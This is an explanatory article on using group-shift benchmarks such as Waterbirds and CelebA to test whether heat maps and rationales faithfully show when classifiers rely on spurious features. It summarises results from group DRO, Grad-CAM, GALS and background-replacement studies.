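# Testing feature attributions and rationales with group-shift benchmarks

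## What group shifts, attributions and rationales are

A classifier is a program that gives each input a label, such as "waterbird" for a photograph or "toxic" for a comment. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and sometimes learn to recognise the wrong thing. For example, if nearly every waterbird in the training photographs has water behind it, a network can label nearly all of them correctly by recognising water. A shortcut, which many papers call a "spurious feature", is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as the water here. A core feature is one that is relevant to the task, such as the bird.

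Researchers build group-shift benchmarks around a known shortcut. They group the examples by label and shortcut, so that a network that relies on the shortcut makes its mistakes in particular groups. Explanation methods are also meant to show what a network relies on. A feature attribution scores how much each pixel, region or word counted in a prediction, and a heat map shows these scores over an image. A rationale is a part of the input, often a few phrases of a text, that a method or model presents as sufficient evidence for the prediction. Either can be wrong, and the benchmarks help researchers check them. If a bird classifier's mistakes show that it relies on the water in the background, a heat map that marks only the bird is wrong, even if it looks sensible.

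### Groups and their sizes

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut, so two labels and two shortcut values give four groups. The shortcut points to the right label in majority groups and to the wrong one in minority groups. In a group shift, how common each group is changes between training and test data, but the kind of examples within each group stays the same.

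In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave this setup its usual form and built its best-known dataset, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs, using outlines that came with it, and pasted them onto scenes from another. Water backgrounds showed an ocean or lake, and land backgrounds showed bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images for a reliable measurement.

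Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water follow the background, while 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land do not. Take a rule that reads only the background and answers "waterbird" whenever it finds water. It gets 4,555 images right, or 95.0%, and scores 0% on both minority groups. A rule that reads only the bird gets everything right. The average separates these two rules by five points, and the minority groups separate them by a hundred. Hence the standard measure in this field, worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst:

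$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

The background rule would score 50% on the evenly split test set if every image counted equally. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which would bring the rule's average back to 95%. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, count every image equally. Average accuracies on Waterbirds can therefore differ between papers just because of the weighting, which does not affect worst-group accuracies.

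Three other datasets recur in this literature, one of faces and two of text. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the training examples in every group:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut value: examples | Shortcut value: examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land: 3,498 | water: 184 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land: 56 | water: 1,057 |
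| CelebA | not blond | female: 71,629 | male: 66,874 |
| CelebA | blond | female: 22,880 | male: 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
| MultiNLI | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
| MultiNLI | neutral | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 |
| CivilComments | toxic | no identity: 12,731 | identity: 17,784 |

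CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell whether the person's hair is blond, and the shortcut is gender. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to tell whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word in the second sentence ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"), an artefact of how crowdworkers produced the data. CivilComments consists of comments on online articles. The task is to tell whether crowdworkers rated a comment as toxic, and the shortcut is a mention of any of eight demographic identities, such as female, Muslim or Black.

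In these three datasets the shortcut is much weaker than the background in Waterbirds. In CelebA, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody, which is right 85.1% of the time. In the sentence-pair dataset, 76.1% of pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions, but most second sentences have no such word, and a rule based only on negation words is right 38.1% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. In CivilComments, 16.4% of comments with an identity mention are toxic and 7.9% of those without, so the best guess from identity mentions alone is "not toxic" for every comment. A network cannot do well on these tasks using the shortcut alone, but the shortcut can still influence close decisions, which is harder to see in an explanation than a network using the background instead of the bird.

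"Majority" and "minority" fit less neatly outside Waterbirds. In CelebA, dark-haired women are the largest group, but being female makes blond hair more likely, so their gender is evidence against the correct label. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) defines the majority group by size, which would make dark-haired women the majority. Blond men are a minority whether groups are defined by size or by this correlation, and most CelebA experiments focus on them.

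CivilComments has two versions, and a worst-group score on one is a poor guide to the score on the other. The table shows the version with four groups. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that set the dataset's training and test split, keeps the eight identities separate and pairs each with the two labels, which makes 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none. On the *WILDS* version, an ordinary language model scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on its worst group.

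### Average loss and worst-group loss

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ so as to reduce a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the network's output for an input *x* departs from the right label *y*. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the *n* training examples. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

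Here *n_g* is the number of examples in group *g*, and *L_g* is the average loss within that group. The second form shows why networks do badly on small groups. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land carry 73.0% of the weight and waterbirds on land carry 1.2%, so a network can fail on almost all of the 56 waterbirds on land while barely raising the overall loss.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, puts a maximum in place of the average:

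$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

The largest group loss is an upper bound on the expected loss under any group shift, because that expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. To train a model that minimizes this bound, Sagawa and colleagues keep a running weight for each group, raise the weight of groups with a high loss, and scale each example's effect on the network by the weight of its group.

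The method needs a group label for every training example, though not at test time, so someone must know the shortcut beforehand. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) call this its key limitation in *AGRO*. Approximate knowledge of the shortcut can still help. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the exact attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

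Their main results, from 2019, show that the objective by itself achieves little. The networks were ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both standard at the time. Accuracies are percentages on test data:

| Dataset and training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
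| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, both kinds of network fitted their training data almost perfectly, with at least 99% accuracy in every group. When the loss is near zero in every group, its average and maximum are too, so the two objectives no longer conflict. The problem was that what the networks had learned about the few training examples in a small group did not generalise to new ones.

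The choice of objective matters again under regularisation, which here means anything that stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a much stronger penalty on large parameters (a coefficient of 1.0 on Waterbirds instead of the usual 0.0001) and early stopping (one pass through the training images instead of 300). Both limits force a network to lose some accuracy. Under ERM, the loss falls on the smallest groups, where it affects the average least, but group DRO cannot lower its objective this way. The early-stopped ERM network on Waterbirds had 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to the results of the rule that uses only the background. Adding a term proportional to 1/√*n_g* to each group's loss, to make a further allowance for small groups, raised the strong-penalty result of group DRO on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

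Later work has reached similar scores with less effort. In 2023 LaBonte and colleagues got 92.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds by retraining only the last layer of an ERM network, using held-out data with equal numbers from each group. The method is based on the hypothesis that an ERM network learns the core feature but gives the shortcut too much weight in its last layer. *HSFM* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis. If it is right, a network can hold plenty of information about the bird but make little use of it, so an explanation has to show which information the network uses.

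Newer training methods can still learn the shortcut. Roder and Schweighofer removed the minority groups from the Waterbirds training data, so the background always matched the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% for ERM, from 82.2% to 27.6% for group DRO and from 90.7% to 15.1% for last-layer retraining. (They stopped training according to ordinary accuracy on the validation data, so these numbers are not exactly comparable with those of 2019.) Their own method, which pastes training birds onto other backgrounds, kept worst-group accuracy at about 92%, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also reports more than 90% with a perfect correlation in training. Large general-purpose models that classify the images without any training on Waterbirds had trouble too. CLIP scored 31.5% on its worst group, and Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% when told to ignore the background.

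### Heat maps and rationales

The gradient map is the oldest attribution method in common use. It shows, for each pixel, how fast a network's score for a class changes as the pixel changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this to make a map for a given image and class. A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which can differ from contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* accounts for the whole output. Similarly, if a network's "waterbird" score is so high that slightly less water would not change it, the map could show no water even if the water produced the score.

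SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in gradient maps. It adds random noise to the image several times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual noise level as 10 to 20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values. *SmoothGrad* (2017) explains that the procedure can be combined with any gradient-based method. It has been shown to make maps more visually coherent, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

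Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline *x′*, often a black image, to the actual input *x*. The score for feature *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

and the scores of all features sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property they call completeness. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so *x* receives 2 × ½ = 1, the full output. The baseline matters, though. A pixel that already equals it gets a score of zero whatever the network does with it, because the first factor vanishes; with a black baseline, that goes for every black pixel.

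Grad-CAM highlights regions of an image. It takes the grids of features in a late layer of an image network, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. The result is enlarged to the size of the image, giving a smooth heat map that can separate a bird from the background but is too coarse to separate individual feathers. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) groups Grad-CAM with the other gradient-based methods.

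Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, using a rule to set how much each unit passes to the units below it. According to Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, the relevance in every layer adds up to the value being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different relevance scores, so the scores depend partly on how a network computes its output.

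Attention weights are a by-product of the transformer, the design behind most language models. They govern how much each word draws on every other word as the network processes a text. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points to several studies that cast doubt on reading these weights as a ready-made heat map of each word's importance. It argues that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be tested.

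A select-then-predict model produces a rationale as part of its prediction. One network picks words from the text, a second predicts the label from those words alone, and the two train together. This guarantees that the second network did not use the words left out, but not that every selected word affected the prediction or that any of them was good evidence. Brinner and Zarrieß list three criteria from earlier work for a sensible rationale. It should be sufficient to predict the right label, leave out nothing relevant, and consist of a few connected passages. A shortcut can meet the first criterion, since the background alone gives the right label for 95% of Waterbirds training images. The second criterion even favours including the shortcut, because a background left out of the rationale would still predict the label.

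### Faithful explanations and good evidence

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it shows what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct. Work on shortcuts also needs the notion of correct evidence, the part of the input that really bears on the task. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing correct evidence with faithfulness, since the right argument for an answer doesn't depend on how any model reached it.

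When a model uses a shortcut, an explanation of its prediction cannot both be faithful and show correct evidence. If a network relies on the background to identify waterbirds, a faithful heat map must highlight the water, but a rationale meant to give good grounds for "waterbird" must leave it out. An experimenter who does not say which is wanted can therefore score the same heat map as a success or a failure.

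The share of a heat map that falls on the bird is therefore no measure of faithfulness. It comes out high for a faithful map of a sound network and equally high for a misleading map of a network that reads the water. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this difficulty in 2017. They considered scoring attributions by how much fell inside hand-drawn boxes around objects, and noted that the surroundings may contribute to a prediction too; no empirical test they could think of told a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. They fell back on axioms. Group-shift benchmarks offer another way out, because the accuracies in each group are evidence about the model that owes nothing to any attribution method. With that in hand, four combinations are possible:

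| | Explanation shows the shortcut | Explanation shows only the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the shortcut** | Error of the model. The explanation is faithful and exposes it. | Error of the model and error of the explanation, which hides it. |
| **Model does not use the shortcut** | Error of the explanation, a false alarm. | No error. |

The top right cell is the most harmful because a faulty model passes inspection. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with its explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. In the bottom left cell, somebody distrusts a sound model or tries to repair it. An evaluation that simply rewards maps for highlighting the bird gives top scores to both cells in the right-hand column and penalises the top left cell, where the explanation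 is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels at all, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. Group-shift tests do use such labels, so they need some care. Using the labels to find out what the model relies on is legitimate, but marking down an explanation because the model's prediction was wrong would be the mistake Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

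Real models rarely fit into one cell, because most rely on both the bird and the background to some degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree too. For select-then-predict models, the two kinds of error partly merge because selecting the rationale is a step in the prediction. If the rationale contains only background, the second network can use only background. There is also no agreed direct test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

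### From a group to a single prediction

Worst-group accuracy is a rate over many examples, while a heat map explains one. Using group accuracy to explain a single example is easier on Waterbirds than elsewhere, because the experimenters chose the backgrounds. The waterbirds shown on water and on land are of the same sort, so a gap in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background. Suppose a network classifies 95% of waterbirds correctly on water and 60% on land. Then it would classify at least 35 in every 100 waterbirds correctly on water but incorrectly on land, so at least 35 of the 40 errors on land come from the background. We can't tell from the accuracies which errors those are, so for any one misclassified bird, the background is only the likely cause.

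The comparison has to be between groups with the same label. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, and a network might do badly on all of them for that reason alone. A low score for waterbirds on land could then be mistaken for reliance on the background. Even a comparison within one label can be ambiguous when nobody controlled the shortcut. *WILDS* cautions that part of the gap on CivilComments may come from groups that are harder or have noisier labels, for example because annotators disagree more often about comments that mention a particular identity. *Mind the Tail* (2026) shows that difficulty can also matter on Waterbirds. With the same number of training images from each group, worst-group accuracy was 52.2% when the selection favoured difficult examples and 64.0% when it favoured easy ones.

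Some individual predictions also provide better evidence than others of whether a model relies on the background. A correct prediction in a majority group provides almost none, because the bird and the background both lead to the same answer. A correct prediction in a minority group is stronger evidence, because something in the image outweighed the background, though the background may still have pushed the model towards the wrong answer. A wrong prediction in a minority group could come from relying on the background, but also from a small or half-hidden bird or a wrong label. Several training methods use misclassified examples as a stand-in for the minority groups, but Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) write in *Out of Spuriousity* that the assumption behind this is "not guaranteed to hold".

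A high worst-group accuracy shows that the model does well even where the shortcut misleads, but it covers only the shortcut that defined the groups. Le and colleagues found that age and beards, as well as gender, were associated with hair colour in an ERM network's internal representation of CelebA. Four groups built from gender and hair colour would not reveal reliance on a beard. A high score also does not prove that the background played no part in the prediction for a given image, since a network may use the background only when the bird is hard to make out. To test this for one photograph, an experimenter has to change the background, leave the bird alone and run the network again.

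## Waterbirds: does the heat map fall on the bird?

Waterbirds is convenient for testing heat maps because the core feature and the shortcut occupy different pixels. The mask that Sagawa and colleagues used to cut out each bird also shows which pixels of the finished image belong to it, so no one has to annotate the images. Researchers can use the mask to measure how much of a heat map falls on the bird. They can also use it to delete or replace the background while leaving the bird unchanged, which tests the network directly.

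Many shortcuts do not occupy separate pixels from the object, as the background does in Waterbirds. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) train networks to attend to the bird and note that their approach needs this separation. It would not work for predicting a person's age if race were the shortcut, because both are visible in the same face.

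A heat map that highlights the bird is correct only if the network uses the bird to classify the image. Scores computed from the bird's mask therefore need to be paired with a measure of whether the network does so, such as accuracy on the minority groups.

### Scoring a map against a mask

The pointing game asks one question of each image: does the highest value in the heat map fall inside the mask? A method's score is the percentage of images that pass. The energy pointing game uses the whole map. It divides the positive attribution inside the mask by all the positive attribution in the image:

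$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{p} M_p A_p^{+}}{\sum_{p} A_p^{+}}$$

Here *A⁺_p* is the attribution at pixel *p*, with negative values set to zero, and *M_p* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Intersection over union (IoU) keeps only the map's pixels above some threshold, then divides the area they share with the mask by the total area that they and the mask cover.

In a hypothetical image of nine cells, three contain the bird. A heat map gives the bird cells the values 10, 4 and 2, and the background cells 6, 6, 6, 3, 2 and 1. The highest value is on the bird, so the map passes the pointing game. The bird cells add up to 16 out of a total of 40, so the energy score is 0.40. For IoU, a threshold at half the maximum keeps four cells, one of them on the bird. The kept cells and the bird together cover six cells, so the IoU is 1/6, or 0.17. Lowering the threshold to a third of the maximum keeps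 five cells, two of them on the bird, and doubles the IoU to 0.33.

The same map therefore succeeds completely on one score and does poorly on another. The bird's size also affects the energy score. A map with the same value in every cell would score 0.33 here, so 0.40 is barely better than no information. Some studies also replace the outline with a bounding box, a rectangle around the object, which is easier to draw but counts any water in the corners as bird.

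### Steering a network with the word "bird"

Petryk and colleagues wanted to stop a network from learning the background without using labels that marked which images were exceptions. Their method, GALS, uses guidance from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can usually locate a bird, although it is poor at classifying the test images as landbirds or waterbirds, with 43.5% accuracy in its worst group. For every training image, they gave CLIP the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", and used Grad-CAM to map the regions that made the image match each phrase. They then averaged the two maps to get a rough guide to where the bird was.

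They then trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with an extra term in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,(1 - G_i)\right|$$

*G_i* is CLIP's map for image *i*, scaled from 0 to 1, *m* is the number of images in the batch, and the derivative is the network's gradient map. Where CLIP detects no bird, 1 − *G_i* is close to 1, so the loss penalizes any sensitivity to those pixels. The penalty is almost zero where CLIP detects a bird, so the network can still learn which features of the bird matter. The network does not need CLIP after training.

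The experiment used the original dataset, Waterbirds-95%, and a version called Waterbirds-100%, in which all 3,694 landbirds in the training set appear on land and all 1,101 waterbirds on water. A model can therefore predict the Waterbirds-100% training labels as well from the background as from the bird. Petryk and colleagues compared GALS with plain training, training that gives the rarer class more weight, and an attention branch network (ABN), which learns without guidance which parts of the image to focus on.

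To score the networks they used the pointing game with maps from RISE. This method hides random parts of an image many times and gives high values to pixels whose presence goes with a high class score. RISE does not use gradients, so a network cannot raise its pointing score simply by making its gradients small in the background. All figures are percentages:

| Training | 95%: pointing game | 95%: worst group | 100%: pointing game | 100%: worst group |
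|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60.0 | 73.1 | 46.5 | 34.3 |
| Class weights | 59.4 | 73.7 | 26.3 | 34.8 |
| ABN | 51.7 | 65.0 | 26.0 | 41.6 |
| GALS | 69.4 | 76.5 | 59.3 | 56.7 |

GALS comes first in every column, and its lead is largest where the background correlates perfectly with the label. When that correlation rises from 95% to 100%, the plain network's worst-group accuracy halves and, as one would hope, its maps peak on the bird less often.

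The other networks trained on Waterbirds-100% fit this pattern poorly. Plain training and class weights give almost the same worst-group accuracy, yet their pointing scores differ by 20 points. ABN has the lowest pointing score but the best worst-group accuracy after GALS. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was about seven points over ten runs, so ABN's lead over the other two baselines is uncertain. Even so, someone choosing between these three by their maps would have picked the plain network, which has the lowest worst-group accuracy.

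GALS also inherits CLIP's mistakes. When CLIP's map misses the bird, the trained network tends to go on using the background.

### Bounding boxes and the reversed task

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, asked how little annotation such steering needs. On Waterbirds-100%, they used bounding boxes for a random 1% of the training images, about 48 pictures. For those images, they added a loss term that rewards attributions inside the box. One version, the Energy loss, is the negative of the energy pointing score, so training directly increases that score. Another, the L1 loss, favors a map that fills the whole box evenly and is empty outside it.

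The models were B-cos networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the image's pixels, with weights that depend on the image. The heat map shows the terms of that sum, so it comes from the network's own calculation.

Rao and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, as Petryk and colleagues had done before them. The training images stay the same, but the task is now to name the background, and the loss rewards attributions outside the box. In both versions they report accuracy for waterbirds on land as the worst group. The figures are percentages averaged over four runs:

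| Guidance | Name the bird: worst group | Name the bird: overall | Name the background: worst group | Name the background: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| L1 loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |

The two worst-group figures without guidance, 43.4% and 56.6%, add up to 100%, as they must if the same networks produced both. These networks give the same answer for "waterbird" and "water", and for a waterbird on land that answer is right in one task and wrong in the other. If the networks were the same, the overall figures also imply that they got 98.8% of the images right when bird and background agreed, and followed the background 61% of the time when the two disagreed.

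The reversed task controls for the possibility that guidance helps for some reason unrelated to where it points. Extra terms in a loss often make a network generalise better, and Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large parameters could change worst-group accuracy a great deal. A general improvement of that kind might well raise accuracy on waterbirds on land, but it could not easily push networks towards opposite answers on the same photographs. With the Energy loss, the networks answered "waterbird" for 56.1% of the waterbirds on land when the guidance pointed at the bird, 43.4% without guidance, and 37.2% when it pointed at the background, so the direction of the guidance made a difference. The evidence is weaker for the L1 loss, whose gain of 2.2 points in the reversed task is smaller than the variation between runs.

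Petryk and colleagues found the same pattern with phrases such as "a photo of a landscape". Worst-group accuracy at naming the background rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. However, they chose training settings by accuracy on validation images that split each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, which gave their networks some extra help by revealing the intended task. Rao and colleagues used a validation set in which the background always matched the bird.

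Neither method came close to removing the shortcut. With the best guidance in each study, the network still misclassified more than 40% of waterbirds on land.

### Good maps without a change in reliance

Both methods train a network to produce a certain kind of map. With a gradient penalty, the network could produce that map and still use the background because, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out, a score can depend on a feature and still have a gradient of zero. If small changes to the background never alter the "waterbird" score, but replacing water with bamboo lowers it, the penalty is zero even though the network uses the background. Training even encourages this, because it rewards a low penalty.

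Rao and colleagues also steered networks on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two large collections of everyday photographs. The Energy loss, which is another form of the energy pointing score, produced the best energy scores. The L1 loss, which trains the attribution to fill the bounding box, produced the best IoU. A researcher could therefore get the best result on either score by choosing the matching loss.

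On VOC, boxes for just 25 images raised the energy score by up to 23 points, while F1, a combined measure of missed and false detections, fell by 0.3 points. The F1 score doesn't show whether the networks stopped using the surroundings, because the test photographs have the same surroundings as the training photographs. A network that still uses the rider to identify a bicycle will continue to do well. In general, Rao and colleagues found that improving the placement of the maps tended to lower accuracy somewhat on these datasets, since useful context was also present at test time.

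It is therefore necessary to measure accuracy on minority groups as well, because a loss on the map can't raise that accuracy unless it changes the network's answers. In the Waterbirds experiments, minority-group accuracy rose with guidance, which is good evidence that the networks came to use the bird more. If only the pointing score had risen, a cosmetic change to the maps would have explained the result equally well.

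There is also evidence from networks that nobody steered. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected object outlines for about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, such as birds, ships and trucks, and called the dataset RIVAL10. They added random noise either to the object or to the background and recorded how far accuracy fell. With *a_fg* as the accuracy when the foreground is noisy and *a_bg* as the accuracy when the background is noisy, they define relative foreground sensitivity as

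$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

where *ā* is the mean of the two. A network with 60% accuracy under foreground noise and 80% under background noise scores 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33, and one with the two accuracies swapped scores −0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean accuracy. Without it, a network that withstands noise almost perfectly would seem indifferent to the object simply because it had little accuracy to lose.

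The networks differed widely on this measure, although all had at least 90% accuracy on clean images. ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors) were much less sensitive to the foreground, relative to the background, than ordinary ResNets. The same was true of networks trained by contrastive methods, which learn by matching related images or captions instead of predicting labels.

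Moayeri and colleagues then drew Grad-CAM maps for the same networks, kept the parts above half the maximum and calculated their IoU with the object outlines. The average overlap was similar across models. An analyst with only the maps would have concluded that the networks used the object to about the same extent, but the noise test showed that they did not.

The noise test also has problems, because heavy background noise produces an image unlike anything in training and might disturb how a network processes the object. But another test in the same study supports the same conclusion. When Moayeri and colleagues painted the backgrounds grey, the adversarially trained ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy.

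Although the maps failed to distinguish between models, they could pick out classes where networks might be relying on the background. By sorting images according to how little of the map fell on the object, Moayeri and colleagues found networks using water to identify ships, and branches and bird feeders to identify birds. Ships and birds were also the classes where noise in the background did the most damage relative to noise in the object.

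### Removing or replacing the background

If the question is whether a network needs the background, a simple approach is to take it away. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, did this with a network that divides an image into segments, scores each one and adds up the scores. For 1,000 test images from Waterbirds, they showed the trained network either the segments alone, with everything else painted in the image's average colour, or everything except the segments. The percentages below give its accuracy. The paper numbers the groups without naming them, and the names here follow the usual order for this dataset:

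| Input | Average | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.7 | 97.6 | 70.5 | 77.0 | 98.2 |
| Foreground only | 84.1 | 88.7 | 78.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| Background only | 61.3 | 90.6 | 30.3 | 34.5 | 97.3 |

Removing the background lowers accuracy by about nine points in both majority groups and raises it by seven or eight in both minority groups. The network was therefore using the background, which helped when it matched the bird and hurt when it didn't. These effects nearly cancel, so average accuracy hardly changes. Given only the background, the network is right more than 90% of the time in the majority groups and about a third of the time in the minority groups, as one would expect if it mostly classifies images by their background.

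The division between foreground and background was rough because Eisenberg and colleagues used the segments their own system had kept instead of the outlines that come with the dataset. Some scenery may have counted as foreground, and pieces of bird may have been left in the background images. That could be why the network got 30.3% right in its worst group from the background alone, when a pure background rule would get nothing right. The test also gives the network one large piece instead of the many segments it saw in training. Eisenberg and colleagues describe the test as a diagnostic, not a new benchmark, which seems right.

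Replacing the background avoids the painted-out areas. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used the dataset's own cut-and-paste procedure to remove the background or substitute a different one, with the bird held fixed. A substituted background is especially suitable here because all the training images are paste-ups already, so the new image looks no stranger than the old ones. They measured the effect of the background on a single photograph as

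$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

where *z_c* is the network's score for the class it originally predicted, *x* is the original image and *x* with the superscript \\*q* is the image with the background changed. A positive value means that the background supported the prediction. The label itself doesn't have to change, so the test can reveal background influence in a correctly classified majority image, where accuracy reveals nothing.

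Wang and Lu also estimated how much of the background's influence remained after various remedies. On their scale, 0 means that the prediction matches the one for the changed image. The results are averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Majority-group accuracy (%) | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.8 | 98.1 | 0.89 |
| Group DRO | 91.0 | 95.8 | 0.64 |
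| Last-layer retraining | 89.8 | 97.0 | 0.61 |
| Background removed from the input | 85.7 | 93.0 | 0.36 |
| Wang and Lu's method | 93.8 | 97.2 | 0.14 |

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 15 points, but the background still has considerable influence on the network's predictions. An attribution that marks some background may therefore be accurate even for a network with high minority-group accuracy. Wang and Lu designed the measure to compare a network before and after a correction, so it is less clear what 0.64 means for a network trained separately.

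Removing the background from the input improves the worst group and harms the majority groups, the same exchange that Eisenberg and colleagues found.

The most important result for heat maps concerns where the background's influence goes inside a network. Wang and Lu ran each network on the original image and on the version with the changed background. At a chosen layer, they copied the values at the background's positions from the changed run into the original run, then let the remaining layers finish. In early layers, this removed most of the background's effect on the output. In later layers it did very little. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the copying typically stopped working about 61% of the way through the network, and 90.8% of the tested images showed a lasting loss of this kind. (The sample included only images for which the background had a clear effect to begin with.)

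In a ResNet, this copying leaves only the bird's positions. If the output still reflects the old background, information about that background must have moved into those positions. This makes Grad-CAM hard to interpret on such networks, because it draws its map from a late layer. A bright area over the bird shows that the network used the values there, but those values may describe the water as well as the bird.

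### Selected Grad-CAM pictures

Recent papers on robustness still offer a few Grad-CAM pictures as evidence that a new method works. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, show maps for three networks trained on Waterbirds. The ERM map spreads over the background, the group DRO map covers part of the bird, and the map for their own method covers the bird's body, head, wings and tail. They write that the pictures "visually demonstrate" that their method suppresses irrelevant features. In their discussion, they don't say how many images show this pattern or how they chose the examples. The method's worst-group accuracy, 91.2%, is much better evidence that it reduces errors caused by the background.

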